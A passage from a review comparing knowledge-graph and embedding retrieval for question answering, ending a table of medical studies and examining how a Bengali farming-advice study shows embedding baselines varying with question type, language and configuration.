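| Xu and colleagues, public health | Existing medical graph, plus documents | Model alone; plain retrieval | 890 | Experts' answer key | Accuracy 79.1% and 62.8% (plain retrieval) | No |
| Ali, Taha and Morsey, clinical questions | Ontology and knowledge graph | ChatGPT-4 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Accuracy 98% and 37% | No |
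| Singh and Chinapla Bharamappa, medicine | Not in the abstract | Embedding retrieval | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | Graph better, no scores | Not in the abstract |

The largest gains in accuracy come from studies in which the baseline had less evidence or none. Of the studies that gave both methods the same papers, only the polymer study had a person judge whether the answers were correct, and the two methods' scores differed by one or two questions.

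### How much the embedding baseline can vary

A weak embedding baseline can easily make any graph look good by comparison, as a study of farming advice shows. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026) tested retrieval on 900 Bengali questions, using material from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. They measured only whether the search found the right item among 2,882, not whether a model then answered correctly.

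Embedding retrieval found the right item in its top ten for 97.0% of safety questions, such as those about pesticide doses, but for only 9.3% of farmers' everyday questions. The safety questions use the same formal terms as the publications, whereas a farmer might describe leaves turning yellow when the relevant publication names the tungro virus. The overall figure of 46.4% doesn't show this difference, and a study could make embedding retrieval look very good or very poor through its choice of questions.

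Retrieval performance also depended on the language of the question. Keyword search did slightly better than embeddings on Bengali questions, at 50.6%, and combining the two reached 53.9%. When Reza and colleagues asked the questions in English but left the publications in Bengali, keyword search fell to 0.4% because hardly any words matched. Embedding retrieval fell only to 42.5%.

A graph that links symptoms to diseases might help answer the farmers' questions. Reza and colleagues extracted 17,501 triples and used them to write 400 of the questions, but did not test a graph search. The published figures imply that embedding retrieval found the right item for about 49% of those 400 questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

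They also found that encoder configuration and passage length could each change recall at 10 by a factor of seven. By comparison, the second climate chatbot had almost three times the recall of the first. A researcher who compares a carefully built graph with a poorly configured embedding baseline could therefore measure a large gain that the graph did not cause.
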